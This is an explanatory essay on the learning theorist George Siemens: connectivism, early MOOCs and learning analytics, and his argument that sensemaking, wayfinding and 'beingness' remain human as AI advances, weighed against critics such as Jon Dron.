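# George Siemens on sensemaking, wellbeing and what remains human alongside AI

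## Who George Siemens is and how he came to the question of the human learner

George Siemens is a learning theorist who studies how digital networks, and now artificial intelligence, change what and how people learn. He devised connectivism, a theory that treats learning as forming and using connections, and in 2008 he taught the first massive open online course (MOOC) with the Canadian educator Stephen Downes. He is now Chief AI and Innovation Officer at Southern New Hampshire University (SNHU), the largest non-profit provider of online higher education in the United States. In 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, he published the essay *The Post-Learning Era in Higher Education* in EDUCAUSE Review. In it he asked the question behind his recent work: what remains for people to learn when technology can outperform them on many basic knowledge tasks? The question grew out of some twenty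 years of teaching with computers and writing about networks. He answered that universities should care less about what students know and more about who they become, which he calls "beingness".

### Laptops in Winnipeg

In the late 1990s Siemens taught at Red River College in Winnipeg, by his account the first college in Canada to move to an exclusively laptop-based programme. He described the experience in a keynote at an online learning conference in Dublin, *Moving beyond "Happy, but not hopeful"* (2019). The new classrooms had power outlets, network ports and fixed desks. Students put their bags under the desks, plugged in their laptops and waited for them to start, then did the reverse when they left. New students found this awkward, but after a few weeks they did it without thinking. During class they explored, chatting over ICQ, an early messaging program, and downloading music. Their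 teachers moved their overhead slides into PowerPoint and otherwise taught as before.

Siemens calls what happened to the students technification, meaning that people's actions become those that a technology and the social arrangements around it make possible. The students who adopted the machine's routine were also the ones for whom it opened a new world, while the teachers kept their habits and gained little. Siemens concluded that a technology's effect depends on a person's position, since the same tool can tighten control over one group and give another a new voice.

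Later in the talk he applied the word more broadly, to things such as the structured curriculum, the scheduled lecture and teaching built around assessment. His view of AI depends on this wider sense. He expected AI to take over the kinds of thinking that people had already technified, as well as the kinds that suit machines anyway. In the EDUCAUSE Review essay he added that humans were meeting AI halfway by letting their learning become routine. If he is right, a school that mainly drills routines is preparing students for the work that machines will take first. The laptop story alone isn't enough to support this view. It is one teacher's recollection, about twenty years later, of a habit of plugging in cables, and it gives no evidence that anyone's thinking changed.

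An older source of Siemens's unease about tools is the Mennonite community in northern Mexico that he comes from. Its leaders believed that technology separated people from God. He does not share their view. In the Dublin keynote, he described technology as an extension of human powers that always brings some loss too.

### Connectivism

In a 2026 interview with Alex Sarlin for the podcast Edtech Insiders, *What Should Universities Teach When AI Knows Everything?*, Siemens described how blogging gave him a happier experience of technology and led to connectivism. While still teaching at Red River, before he began a doctorate, he used an RSS reader, a program that gathers new posts from many websites in one place, to follow fifty or a hundred people around the world who wrote about educational technology. One post might explain how to set up a course site in Blackboard or Moodle, and the next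 might be about something he had never thought to look for. Nobody had arranged the material in a sequence. Around the same time he was reading Marcy Driscoll's textbook on the psychology of learning, and none of the theories in it matched his experience.

His own attempt, *Connectivism*, is dated December 2004 and appeared in a journal in 2005. Siemens contrasted it with three established schools. Behaviourism treats learning as a change in observable behaviour, cognitivism as processing and storing information in the mind, and constructivism as learners building their own understanding from experience. He argued that all three locate learning inside a person, so they don't address knowledge that people store and manipulate with technology, and they fail to describe how organisations learn.

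The alternative uses terms from the study of networks. A node is anything a learner can connect to, such as a person, a field, an idea or a database. Learning is the process of connecting specialised nodes, and a capable learner maintains those connections, draws on diverse opinions and sees links between fields. Choosing what to learn is part of learning, because an answer that is right today may be wrong tomorrow if the information behind it changes. For the same reason, Siemens wrote, "The pipe is more important than the content within the pipe," meaning that the capacity to find out more matters more than what a person knows at present.

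One of the paper's eight principles, that learning may reside in non-human appliances, has drawn fresh attention since the arrival of AI. Siemens defined learning as "actionable knowledge", which can reside in an organisation or a database as well as in a person. Further on in the paper, he added that knowledge in a database has to reach the right people in the right context before it counts as learning, so a database that nobody consults doesn't hold learning. *Connectivism*, a University of British Columbia blog post on his arguments, concludes that learning resides in computers and software only in the sense that they help people make connections. This interpretation fits the paper better than a literal one. It means the principle is about people, whose ability to act depends partly on things outside their heads, and leaves open whether a machine can learn. By 2020 Siemens had gone further,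 and in the EDUCAUSE Review essay he counted algorithms and automated agents among a student's learning peers.

Connectivism's status as a learning theory was disputed from early on. Kop and Hill (2008), in *Connectivism*, asked whether existing theories still met learners' needs or whether digital technology called for a new one. Some of the original support for connectivism also looks weaker now. The 2005 paper relied on the "half-life of knowledge", the time between when knowledge is gained and when it becomes obsolete, and on a training association's estimate that the world's knowledge was doubling every eighteen months. In Dublin, Siemens himself listed the half-life of knowledge among the clichés of his profession. He did not give up connectivism, but without such figures it rests much more on his and his fellow bloggers' experience than on any measured rate of change.

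### How information shapes what people need to learn

Connectivism rests on a broader premise that Siemens has held through every later change of subject. He told Sarlin that to understand the future of education, one has to understand how people create, absorb and validate information. He calls this the architecture of information, and when it changes, what people need to learn changes too.

A student with a textbook receives material that an author has selected, an editor has checked and a teacher has put in order. Someone following a hundred blogs in an RSS reader has to do all of that alone, judging sources quickly, noticing when two of them conflict and combining material that was not written to fit together. Siemens made the same point in 2005, arguing that assessing the worth of knowledge becomes a skill in its own right when knowledge is abundant, though people hardly notice doing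 it when knowledge is scarce. In 2020 he applied the premise to institutions, arguing that libraries and academies reflect what the information technology of their time made possible.

The premise is plausible, but Siemens's example favours it, because he was a working teacher reading about his own trade among people he knew. A beginner opening the same hundred blogs would have had little idea whom to believe. Siemens conceded a similar point to Sarlin, saying that a student far from any university may need a structured introductory course before they can join a conversation among practitioners. The concession also counts against the slogan about the pipe. Abundant information makes judgement more valuable, but knowledge is no less valuable, because judging a source usually takes some knowledge of its subject.

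Siemens thinks AI changes the architecture again, though his view of its role has changed. In 2020 he called AI a node with a growing presence in the learner's network. When Sarlin asked in 2026 whether AI would become the new central expert, he answered that it was more of a connector than a node, closer to the RSS feed. He explained this with an example from his teaching at the University of Texas, where he faced 150 students and knew his material but nothing about what each of them wanted from it. In contrast, a person brings their own questions, context and notes to an AI system.

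The comparison with RSS holds only partly. A feed delivers posts as they were written, with names attached. A language model composes a new text, which can leave out disagreements between sources and include false references. When Siemens trained SNHU's senior leaders to use AI, he told them that they needed to be amazed by it and also, at some point, embarrassed by a citation they had forgotten to check. Connectivism did not have to account for how learners would do that checking when the tool that gathers the information also rewrites it. Siemens told Sarlin that he kept meaning to write about what AI does to learning theory.

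### The open course and learning analytics

When academics pushed back against connectivism, Siemens decided that explaining it was the wrong approach. He and Downes organised an open online course at the University of Manitoba, "Connectivism and Connective Knowledge", so that people could experience learning in a network. In *The MOOC of One* (2014), Downes recalled that they expected about 22 students and got about 2,200, so the course "became massive only by accident". Siemens remembers its design as the RSS idea again, with many people writing in many places and something like a daily email to pull their writing together. The turnout shows that people were curious, but not how much they learned.

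When Coursera and edX took up the MOOC, they scaled instruction from the centre and largely left out the network. Siemens told Sarlin that his first reaction was that these courses were not what he and Downes had wanted. He came round when he saw people in other parts of the world gaining skills that had been out of their reach. He would still prefer courses to be more social, but he thinks it arrogant to insist that everyone learn his way.

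The open courses also produced data whenever participants attended a presentation or joined a discussion online. In 2010 Siemens emailed colleagues around the world to propose a conference on using such data in education. The field that resulted is learning analytics, the collection and analysis of data about learners to understand and improve their learning. According to his University of South Australia profile, he chaired its first international conference, in Banff in 2011, and was a founding president of the Society for Learning Analytics Research. He also built a master's degree in the subject at the University of Texas at Arlington. It took five years and a document of about 500 pages, and he now cites it as an example of how slowly universities respond to change.

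In Dublin he summed up the sequence as a mock genealogy: "Blogs begat connectivism. Connectivism begat MOOCs. MOOCs begat learning analytics." He then said he was uneasy about the future of education and wanted a turn to the human. His interests probably didn't develop in so neat an order, since his 2011 doctoral thesis was already about how people make sense of scattered information. Awkwardly for someone who worried about tools reshaping learners, he had helped to found learning analytics, which turns learners' behaviour into data. By 2015 he was publicly breaking with companies that, in his view, treated students as components of their software.

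### From Adelaide to New Hampshire

Siemens helped to found the Centre for Change and Complexity in Learning (C3L), a research centre at the University of South Australia in Adelaide that studied the relation between human and artificial cognition. C3L's *Annual Report 2020* describes a week-long congress he led that January, where specialists in cognition, education and computer science discussed what to automate and which skills would stay human. His essay for EDUCAUSE Review dates from the same period. Both documents give his title as co-director, while later biographies call him the founding director.

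The move to SNHU is harder to date. Times Higher Education's *Online pioneers begin urgent pursuit of value from AI* (January 2024) reported that Paul LeBlanc, then the university's president, was assembling a small AI team with Siemens as its best-known member. The title of Siemens's September 2025 blog post, which Downes summarised in his newsletter, OLDaily (2025), refers to two and a half years of "building an AI university". That would put the start in early 2023. In the 2026 interview, Siemens spoke of joining SNHU "last year", presumably meaning his present post.

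The venture that came out of this work appears as Human Systems in some biographies and as Matter and Space in others. ASU+GSV Summit's *Dr. George Siemens*, a speaker page for an education-technology conference, lists him as co-founder and chief scientist of "SNHU's Human Systems". The biography for his talk *Shifting Power* repeats most of that text almost word for word but names Matter and Space instead. Similarly, EDUCAUSE's *Paul LeBlanc* lists LeBlanc as board chair of Human Systems, a start-up co-founded with Siemens and funded by SNHU, while ASU+GSV Summit's *Paul LeBlanc* lists him as former board chair of Matter and Space. None of the four biographies mentions a change of name, but they almost certainly describe one company.

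In *George Siemens on Why Universities Must Stop Outsourcing AI*, Siemens told Allison that he, LeBlanc and the psychologist Tanya Gamby started Matter and Space, with SNHU as the only investor. He said the university took the platform in-house after a series of pilots. LeBlanc left in October 2025. Downes (2025) noted that by that December the company's web address led to SNHU's site.

### Keynotes, essays and a newsletter

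Siemens has set out his ideas about AI mostly in keynotes, short essays, interviews and posts on his blog, elearnspace. His farewell to educational technology is no longer on the blog, but the critic Audrey Watters quotes a passage from it in *Matter and Dystopia*.

The fullest running source is his newsletter, Sensemaking, AI, and Learning, or SAIL, which goes back at least to the summer before ChatGPT. In SAIL's *AI Futures, Metaversity, AI Infrastructure, Social Credit* (2022), Siemens wrote that AI mattered in education because it would change how people relate to information and to one another, which applies the premise of connectivism to a new technology. A typical issue has a few paragraphs of comment followed by annotated links. The SAIL archive shows an irregular schedule, with issues sometimes twice a week and sometimes several months apart. The newsletter is good evidence of what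 he was reading and thinking in a given month, but he also had a product to build. In SAIL's *Conference, Comet, Agents* (2025), he presented the platform he had been developing as a key approach for the future of higher education.

The rest are research papers, most of them written with colleagues, so their findings and proposals are not his alone. The work he signs alone is nearly all argument, and he usually takes any figures in it from others. In Dublin and again in 2026, for example, he cited a survey by Kaggle, a website for data scientists, which found that 59 per cent of data scientists had learned their skills through MOOCs or other independent study. Siemens uses it to argue that universities cannot keep pace with new fields. But the survey covers a single young occupation whose members work at computers all day, and nurses or teachers might have answered very differently.

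## Sensemaking and the argument for a "post-learning era"

Siemens thinks that as machines take over much of what schools teach, people should turn to sensemaking, wayfinding and meaning making. He has used these terms for more than a decade, often together and seldom with a definition. His argument for a "post-learning era" depends on what the terms mean and whether machines can do these things too.

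### Sensemaking, wayfinding and meaning making

In the Dublin keynote, Siemens explained sensemaking as "integrating and connecting information into coherent narratives". In *Learning Analytics*, Siemens (2013) had earlier described it as the "social cognitive processes" that people use to understand the world and the data they encounter, so they do it partly with others. According to his doctoral research, people need a coherent view before they can decide, plan and act, and sensemaking serves that purpose.

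Wayfinding is navigating a large, changing body of information and people. In *George Siemens Open Online Courses*, Siemens (2011) described learners as "information foragers and navigators" who rely on cues and symbols. Meaning making is working out why something matters in a life or a community. Siemens doesn't separate it from sensemaking, and in Dublin he spoke of the need to "make meaning or sensemake". Yet the "crisis of meaning" he saw among young people was about hope, which well-organised information doesn't supply.

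All three differ from learning facts, because someone can know many facts about a subject without understanding how they fit together. Siemens complained in the keynote that the word "learning" covers too much, from hearing that a friend is pregnant to mastering calculus. He compared this to having only the word "food" for both garlic and chocolate.

His 2026 interview with Sarlin, the day after Anthropic released a new AI model, Fable, offers an example. Sarlin said nobody would find out about the model by asking a computer science professor, and people would have to piece it together from what hundreds of others were posting online. Siemens said he now spends more of his day on such work than on the kind of learning he did at university. He imagined a person waking up to the news and asking what it means, what examples there are and how to apply it to their job.

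Suppose that person writes training manuals for a factory. The release notes give her facts, such as the price and the test scores. Through wayfinding, she finds the few people who have tried the model on long technical documents and learns to skip those who are selling something. Sensemaking is fitting their reports to what she knows of her own work, until she can say, for instance, that the model could draft the manuals but someone would still have to watch the operators at their machines. Whether she wants a job made up of the remaining work is a question of meaning, and Siemens's own version of the example extends to a person's family and community.

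### What people did in an open course

Siemens studied these activities well before he wrote about AI. In *Making Sense of Complexity in Open Information Environments*, he described learners who find a TED talk in one place, a Yale lecture in another and a lesson plan in a third, and must combine them into one view of the topic. Teachers tend to assume that a course will do this for students. In a 2011 presentation, Siemens called this assumption mistaken because "coherence is a personal thing" (quoted in Downes, 2011, *Information foraging and social networks*).

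In *ORIENTATION*, his doctoral research, Siemens (2012) examined how people coped in an open online course with over 2,200 participants. He used social network analysis, which maps who interacts with whom, to find patterns of participation. To identify the learners' techniques and strategies, he used grounded theory, which builds categories from the material instead of testing a hypothesis fixed in advance.

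The result was the Sensemaking Wayfinding Information Model, or SWIM. According to the model, people orient themselves through self-directed activities, their social networks and technology. They form an identity within the group, navigate the material, talk to one another and offer their own understanding to others, which is called "sensegiving". They do much of this by naming concepts, drawing diagrams and recording videos. A participant who posts a diagram of the week's readings must first decide how the readings fit together, and others can then use the diagram to orient themselves. Siemens also found that active, sustained involvement mattered to the networks that formed.

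A study of this design can show what participants did and what they thought helped, but not that drawing diagrams led to better understanding than reading quietly, since the people who drew may have been those who already grasped the subject. Quiet readers also barely appear on a map of interactions. The enrolment matches the figure Downes gave for their 2008 course, so Siemens may well have been studying a course he had helped to design. The thesis offers no evidence on whether only people can make sense of information, the question that later became central, because SWIM describes how people did so before generative AI existed.

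### Fragments and the illusion of understanding

By 2019 Siemens was more worried about what networks do to understanding. He said in Dublin that learning forms coherence, but networks deliver fragments. The fragments bring lucky discoveries but also leave people with knowledge that doesn't fit together. He connected this with the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something until a few questions show that they don't. As evidence he cited Rebecca Lawson of the University of Liverpool, who found that students had a "sketchy and shallow" understanding of everyday objects. He also cited *A Private Universe*, a film in which Harvard graduates wrongly explain the seasons.

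Together, the examples suggest that people overrate their understanding however they acquired it. Neither has much to do with networks. People don't get their ideas about household objects from a news feed, and the Harvard graduates had been through a highly structured education. Siemens himself used the film to criticise testing.

He advised teachers to guide students through disorderly material and to question whether what a student knows is coherent. That advice still holds, and AI arguably makes the questioning more necessary. A chatbot's answer already connects the ideas, so a reader can easily mistake the coherence of the text for their own understanding.

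### The eight steps to a post-learning era

Siemens set out his case in Dublin as an "eight-point logic", which runs roughly as follows:

1. People learn constantly and by nature, and can't help doing so.
2. They create institutions that reflect the information technology of their time.
3. As information grew, they developed classification schemes and encyclopedias to capture it, and schools, universities and workplaces to share it.
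4. With global connectivity and new ways of generating information, these means appear inadequate for passing on the scope of human knowledge.
5. Data science and analytics developed in response, to organise the new volume of information.
6. AI is now emerging as a more significant trend, and it begins to overlap with human thinking.
7. AI outperforms people in many learning tasks, which raises the question of what technology can't duplicate.
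8. If machines can outlearn people, and don't have to teach each new generation afresh, people need to reconsider their relationship with data and learning.

He concluded that humanity was entering a post-learning era, in which technology does traditional learning at least as well as people do and existing institutions are inadequate for the learning people need. Sensemaking then becomes the "critical need".

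The version published in EDUCAUSE Review the following year omits the first step from the list but keeps it in the surrounding text. The next seven steps are almost unchanged. In a new eighth step, educators decide which tasks make sense for people and which for technology, which makes the conclusion about people part of the argument. Siemens wrote that human knowledge work will "conceivably" focus on sensemaking, wayfinding, meaning making and related creative and cultural activities "that remain uniquely human". The essay's definition of post-learning also focuses less on failing institutions and more on educators exploring activities that AI is unlikely to take over.

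The name is misleading, because the argument's first step is that learning never stops. If Siemens is right, education built around taking in knowledge and giving it back will end. Later issues of his newsletter put this more carefully. In SAIL's *Broadening Learning, ELAI, Safetey, Regulation*, he wrote that knowing things will matter less and less, but that he was not saying people can do without core concepts and skills. SAIL (2025) states that people become "somewhat obsolete" as holders of knowledge, as the present system defines that role, if AI accelerates exponentially and sets its own goals.

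### Does sensemaking stay human?

Some of the early steps are questionable. No school ever passed on all of human knowledge. Societies divided it among specialists, and an abundance of information doesn't by itself show that this division has stopped working. The seventh step was also weaker in 2020 than it sounded because, according to the essay itself, machines often outperformed people only in "very bounded and domain-specific settings". Progress in AI has since strengthened that step but weakened the conclusion.

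Siemens reasons that machines take over the traditional learning tasks, so sensemaking is left to people. This only follows if something prevents machines from doing sensemaking too, and the eight steps don't identify any such barrier. Elsewhere in the keynote, Siemens suggested that the human advantage "may rest in culture", where humanity stores its most significant knowledge, but language models train on the written part of that knowledge. They also routinely do what he defines as sensemaking, which is connecting scattered information into a coherent narrative. For example, the manual writer could give Fable her job description, ask what Fable means for her job, and have a readable answer within a minute.

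People once had a practical reason to think sensemaking was safe from automation. In an early note, Downes agreed with Siemens that the software for it was "pathetic". He suggested that sensemaking is pattern recognition, and that machines struggle to recognise any but the most obvious patterns. That was a fair account of the tools of the time, but engineers have since overcome much of this technical difficulty.

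Siemens was franker on this point in the keynote than in the essay. He said that he and his colleagues in Australia were "struggling to find" which uniquely human attributes people would retain. A few months later, the essay presented the answer as the conclusion of an argument, with no new evidence for it.

Siemens's older remark that coherence is personal offers a better defence. A machine that lifts a weight doesn't make anyone stronger. Similarly, an account that the manual writer hasn't worked through may be accurate and still not be hers, so she can't defend it to her manager or notice when it goes out of date. This is a good reason to teach sensemaking, and it would hold however much AI advanced. But it is about what people need for themselves, and doesn't show that employers will pay for it. In Dublin, Siemens also wanted sensemaking to secure people's continued "relevance", and to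 support that he would need to show that human sensemaking adds something to what the machines produce.

Siemens also sees these capacities as vulnerable. In SAIL's *Only now matters, New Tools, Wellness* (2025), he expected AI to speed up an "assault on human attention and meaning making", and asked how to prepare learners for that. Even a distinctively human ability can weaken if people stop using it. On this reading, the essay's phrase "remain uniquely human" works better as a goal for schools than as a forecast.

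### The person as the central node

By 2026 Siemens was advising people to put their "personal knowledge architecture" in order, which he told Sarlin is the most important thing they can do now. He means a person's own organised notes and records, which AI tools can read and which stay with the person. At the end of the day he dictates reflections into Obsidian, which keeps notes as plain text files, and he also adds material such as meeting notes. He advises others to save their best emails too. He says the file format hardly matters because AI can convert one into another.

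As an example of how AI can work on existing material, Siemens describes turning a paper he has already written into slides, which he calls "information transmutation". The ideas are his own, and AI changes their form. He also has software agents scan the morning's news about AI and education. In this arrangement, the person is the main node and chooses when and where to connect to other tools, while AI acts as a connector rather than the central expert. Siemens thinks that anyone who comes to AI without answers or hypotheses of their own misses the real opportunity.

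Siemens has two reasons for wanting people to own the records. Universities usually cut off students' access to a course site a year or so after they finish, so graduates lose the work behind their grades. AI companies may create a similar problem. In the June 2025 issue of SAIL, Siemens predicted that these companies would use a system's memory of its users to keep those users from leaving, as social networks use people's friends. He was interested in services that carry one memory across several models, though he called the one he tried "glitchy". Keeping plain files on one's own computer is a cruder solution but probably a more durable one.

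People can keep a good archive without understanding what is in it. In Dublin, Siemens quoted Plato's complaint that people who rely on writing will recall things only "by means of external marks", and a second brain made of text files is open to the same complaint. It also suits people who already have material to put in it. Siemens has decades of papers and correspondence, while a first-year student has very little and may not know which of it is any good. Siemens seems aware of this. According to *Aotearoa AI Tertiary Network (ATAIN)* (2026), an attendee's notes on a talk he gave that February, he argued that universities can't just send students to ChatGPT or Claude, because novices need structure, a curriculum and support.

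He tried the approach at SNHU with a course called Architect Your Work. It ran for six weeks, first for the university's executive council and then for a wider group of senior leaders. Siemens told Sarlin he asked participants not to worry about AI literacy, since any definition of it can change overnight, and to find out for themselves when the technology is useful. They began with an ordinary chatbot, Anthropic's Claude. They then moved to projects, which keep related material together, and to building a "skill", a set of instructions the system can reuse. By the end they were organising their own notes into a second brain.

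One executive with about 35 years in higher education told him it was the most significant learning experience of her life. When he asked the second group whether they would be disappointed to lose Claude, they answered with a resounding yes and said their productivity would drop. These are participants' reports, passed on by the man who designed and taught the course. The second answer is ambiguous, because people who had become dependent on the tool would say the same. The participants were also experienced managers who could judge Claude's work against their own knowledge, so their experience is a poor guide to how students would fare.

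### Handing over the sensemaking itself

Siemens's critics worry that people will let AI do their sensemaking along with everything else. This is usually called cognitive surrender, which means letting AI do one's thinking rather than just giving it a limited task. Jon Dron, an education researcher at Athabasca University in Canada, had developed a theoretical version of this worry by the end of ChatGPT's first year.

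In *The Human Nature of Generative AIs and the Technological Nature of Humanity*, Dron (2023) distinguished hard technique, which must be correct and varies little, from soft technique, which is flexible and individual. Spelling a word and telling the time are hard in this sense, while writing a sentence and designing software are soft. A musician needs both, because she must put her fingers in the right places, but listeners mostly value how she plays the notes. Dron argued that until recently machines performed only hard technique and their users supplied the soft, but generative AI can do both. If people habitually offload "the processes of sensemaking and creative application", later generations may never develop those abilities.

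Dron's objection concerns the weak point in the post-learning argument. Siemens expected machines to take over routine work and leave flexible, interpretive work to people, but Dron describes a technology that can do both. Dron's argument is theoretical and not based on an experiment, and he warned that its predictions beyond the immediate future would most likely be wrong. He also drew on connectivism, so he shares many of Siemens's assumptions.

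Three years later, his view of the danger was much the same. In *Some things I have learned about generative AI*, Dron (2026) wrote that a tool extends what a person can do, whereas generative AI replaces it. He thought that calling AI a tool greatly overestimates people's agency, and compared their control over it to their control over a dog. If so, a person with a well-organised archive may be less of a central node than Siemens hopes, because the AI that is supposed to connect things also decides how to put them together. Dron still keeps a place for people, since in his view a language model generates at most "a latent meaning waiting for us to grasp it". This separates the two words that Siemens runs together, since a machine can do the work of sensemaking, but there must still be a person to whom the result matters.

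Siemens only partly answers the charge of surrender. He told Sarlin that much of the debate judges AI by the values of the existing system, in which knowledge belongs in a student's head and outsourcing it counts as surrender. He is more interested in whether AI allows a new relationship between people and knowledge, and expects the two outlooks to coexist for now. He said of the leaders he had trained that "no one is dumbing down" and that they were doing bigger things. This is a reasonable reply to people who mainly miss memorisation, but Dron is concerned with the ability to interpret and create, which the leaders had acquired long before they used Claude.

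Other critics would also object to the training. Second Breakfast's *Secret Agent Man* describes the AI training that technology companies offer to schools as brand marketing, and calls technology training itself "cognitive surrender". That criticism is too sweeping for Siemens's course, which at least taught people to keep their records in a form they could take elsewhere, but it does apply to his question about losing Claude, which measured attachment to a product.

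Research on students gives some support to the worry. *AI self-replacement*, an article about the OECD's Digital Education Outlook 2026 conference, cites evidence from the conference's first day of better performance alongside losses in learning. It also describes what the researcher Dragan Gasevic calls "metacognitive laziness", in which learners stop planning and checking their own thinking because the machine seems to do it for them. Dron's argument would predict this pattern, though a loss in learning does not establish a loss of sensemaking. To measure sensemaking, researchers could have people work through an unfamiliar topic with or without AI, then take the AI away and question them on how the parts of the topic fit together, as Siemens wanted teachers to do in 2019.

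His own precaution, which he stressed in the February 2026 talk according to the account in *Aotearoa AI Tertiary Network (ATAIN)*, is to define, think and plan before creating anything with AI. The manual writer would write down what she expects Fable to change about her job before asking it, so that she could check its answer against her own. The same notes record, with a sad face, that students tend to rely on AI instead of learning with it.

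## Which human capacities last as AI improves

Sensemaking is one of several capacities that Siemens expects people to keep. Over ten years he has also named communication, creativity, empathy, judgment and others. Every version of the list is based on beingness, his idea that education should attend to who a person becomes.

### Becoming a doctor

In the Dublin keynote, Siemens introduced beingness as a "fuzzy concept" and explained it through the professions. He argued that students become teachers, lawyers or doctors more than they acquire the knowledge of one. Exams mostly test knowledge like the signs of sepsis, which a medical student can memorise and a language model can list. By the time she is a doctor, the student also notices when a patient has gone quiet, knows when to wake a senior colleague, and answers for the decision if it turns out badly. Siemens thinks this change in the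 person is the main thing a graduate gains.

Siemens described education as more "ontological than epistemological", meaning that it has more to do with being than with knowing. In EDUCAUSE Review he credited the phrase "from epistemology to ontology" to Ronald Barnett, a British scholar of higher education, and cited Barnett's *Supercomplexity and the Curriculum* (2000). Barnett uses "supercomplexity" to describe a world in which even the frameworks people use to understand it are in dispute, so no fixed body of knowledge can prepare a student for it. He was writing more than twenty years before ChatGPT, so his case for educating the whole person doesn't depend on what machines can or can't do, and is stronger for that reason than the case Siemens built on it.

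Siemens drew on the psychologist Cecilia Heyes for his view of culture as a store of knowledge. Her "cognitive gadgets" are ways of thinking that people learn from those around them instead of inheriting genetically. On this view, a student picks up a doctor's way of thinking by spending years among doctors. It also implies that a profession can lose a way of thinking if its older members stop passing it on.

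Siemens gave his fullest definition of beingness in *Beingness*, an elearnspace essay he shared in March 2023 in SAIL's *Beingness, USA AI Innovation Ecosystem, Psychology*. He argued that knowledge used to be expensive because books and tuition cost money, but the internet made it cheap, so education must now find its value in "not what we know but who we are". He included morality, relationships, care for one's own mental health, and the ability to hold differing viewpoints gracefully. He also included understanding the AI in daily life, negotiating with it, and finding inspiration both in ChatGPT and in a forest.

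The argument from cost is weaker than it looks. Siemens himself noted that people now give up attention to gain knowledge, and several years of attention is a lot to ask of a working adult. The definition is also too broad to guide a curriculum. In Dublin he had mocked lists of "future skills" for vague entries such as navigating ambiguity, yet his own definition includes the ability to navigate complexity and "traverse uncertainty". He admitted in the essay that he was unsure how anyone would teach beingness. His example of the doctor is more useful, because experienced doctors can watch a trainee at work and judge whether she has become one of them.

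### "Happy, but not hopeful"

The Dublin keynote took its title from a remark by Siemens's son. While reading about climate change and inequality, Siemens asked his son whether the constant bad news was depressing, and the boy answered, "I'm happy, but I'm not hopeful."

Siemens took this as a sign of a wider crisis among the young. He considered whether they could find hope in the economy, religion, technology or education, and rejected each one. He said universities tell young people that they can't get a job without a degree, then fit them to the existing system and, especially in the United States, leave them in debt for years. He thought universities should give students a sense of agency and optimism as well as prepare them for work.

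A single remark from his son can't establish how a generation feels, and Siemens offered no survey of young people's hopes. The remark is still useful for distinguishing two attitudes, since a student may enjoy her days and also expect the world to get worse. But it is hard to reconcile with beingness as a remedy, because Siemens's son did not seem to lack any personal capacity. He had formed an opinion about the world, and a graduate of excellent character would face the same climate and debts. Siemens conceded much of this when he said the problem was the system, not personal effort.

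He also asked educators to talk less about what is changing and more about what people are becoming. To explain what he thought people had lost, he described spending his first six years on a farm without electricity near Cuauhtémoc, Mexico. When his family wanted noodle soup, they chose a chicken they had raised and killed it, whereas someone eating chicken tenders never sees the bird. He gave a more practical reason in April 2023, in SAIL's *Change vs Becoming, AI Lecture Series*. His early talks had explained blogs, wikis and podcasts to people who hadn't heard of them, but nearly everyone had heard of generative AI within months, so there was less point in describing it.

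"Becoming" covers both what people choose and what happens to them. A medical student sets out to be a doctor, while the students in Winnipeg fell into a laptop routine without deciding to. Siemens's appeal is best read as a request that people choose more of what they become.

### Ten years of lists

The capacities that Siemens wants students to develop appear in several kinds of document, some written with or by other people. McNeal (2016) interviewed him and reported his views in her own words in *‘Our Technology Is Our Ideology’*. The 2020 list comes from his own essay. *Rethinking the entwinement between artificial intelligence and human learning* (Markauskaite, Marrone and colleagues, 2022) has eleven authors, and Siemens wrote one section himself. In SAIL's *What's left for humans?* (June 2023), he named three areas where people remain unique. He wrote EDUCAUSE Review's *The AI Tsunami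 Is Here* (2025) with five co-authors, and he gave Sarlin the latest version of his list in 2026.

| Year | Capacities | What he or his co-authors claimed |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 (reported) | Self-regulation, communication, self-awareness, affect, networking | They set people apart from machines |
| 2020 | Sensemaking, wayfinding, meaning making, creativity | They will probably stay outside AI's domain |
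| 2022 (his own section) | Interpreting AI output, putting it to use, judging its ethics, and moving up to creativity and sensemaking | AI is less capable in creativity and sensemaking |
| 2023 | Beingness, complex and networked problem solving, consciousness | People remain unique in these areas |
| 2025 (with co-authors) | Empathy, creativity, ethical reasoning, humor, love | Nobody can automate them |
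| 2026 | Judgment, wisdom and insight, coupled with technical skills and self-regulation | Learners will need them |

Communication disappears from the lists after 2016, and by 2023 anyone could ask a chatbot to write a letter. Self-regulation drops out, then returns in 2026 as something a good teammate needs, not as something that separates people from machines. Creativity is on the 2020, 2022 and 2025 lists but not the 2023 list. It isn't among the capacities he singled out for Sarlin either, although he still wanted assessment that would unlock it. Humor and love appear only in the article he wrote with the psychologist Tanya Gamby and others, so including them may not have been his idea. Sensemaking is missing from that article's list of traits that nobody can automate, but he returned to it when he spoke to Sarlin.

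Siemens's claims about what AI cannot do became stronger as AI improved. In 2020, when chatbots were still poor, he wrote only that certain activities were "likely to remain" beyond AI. Five years later, with far better models in use, he and his co-authors wrote that their five traits "cannot be automated". They gave no evidence for this, and elsewhere in the article they stress how often the technology surprised them.

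Siemens had earlier taken a more cautious position in a paper he wrote with Markauskaite and others. For about three months, the co-authors answered the same five questions in a shared online document, at first without reading one another's answers. Dragan Gašević argued that people would need to regulate their own learning. Oleksandra Poquet drew on the economist Amartya Sen and emphasised the freedom to choose how AI affects one's thinking. Simon Buckingham Shum proposed the skill of using diagrams to help a group agree on what its problem is. These are expert opinions, which the researchers did not claim to have tested.

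In their joint discussion, Markauskaite and colleagues noted that people are usually advised to stay relevant by cultivating creativity, complex problem-solving and critical analysis. But AI was already advancing in all of these, they pointed out, and they asked what would keep people relevant once automation no longer required them. This is a good objection to the list Siemens signed in 2025.

Such a list can date quickly. In his own section of the paper, Siemens advised people to move their work to areas where AI was less capable. His examples of creative work that would matter more were brainstorming and divergent thinking, which means producing many different ideas. About a year later, on elearnspace, he included divergent thinking among the things a person could get from a language model.

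### Cognitive escalation

Siemens calls this move to harder work "cognitive escalation". The phrase was the title of a webinar he announced in SAIL's *Escalating Cognition, AI Lies, AGI, The Law is Coming for GAI* (2023), though the advice in his 2022 section already contained the idea.

Programming shows how this is supposed to work. At first, junior programmers write routine code while senior ones decide what to build and check the results. When AI learns to write routine code, more programmers move up to giving it clear instructions and checking what it produces. This work is worth more than writing code by hand, until AI improves at instructing and checking too and programmers have to move again.

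Siemens has given different answers about whether some human capacities will last as AI improves. In SAIL's *Jobs. Beingness* (2025), he wrote that people would keep abstracting up a level and eventually arrive at sensemaking, wayfinding and meaning making, which implied an end point where people still had a role. In his interview with Allison he was less sure. "But my concern is that this doesn't stop," he said, because AI keeps advancing on each new level that people create. The interview is undated, but he spoke of SNHU having recently taken back Matter and Space, which it did in 2025, so he probably gave it late that year or early in 2026, some months before he spoke to Sarlin.

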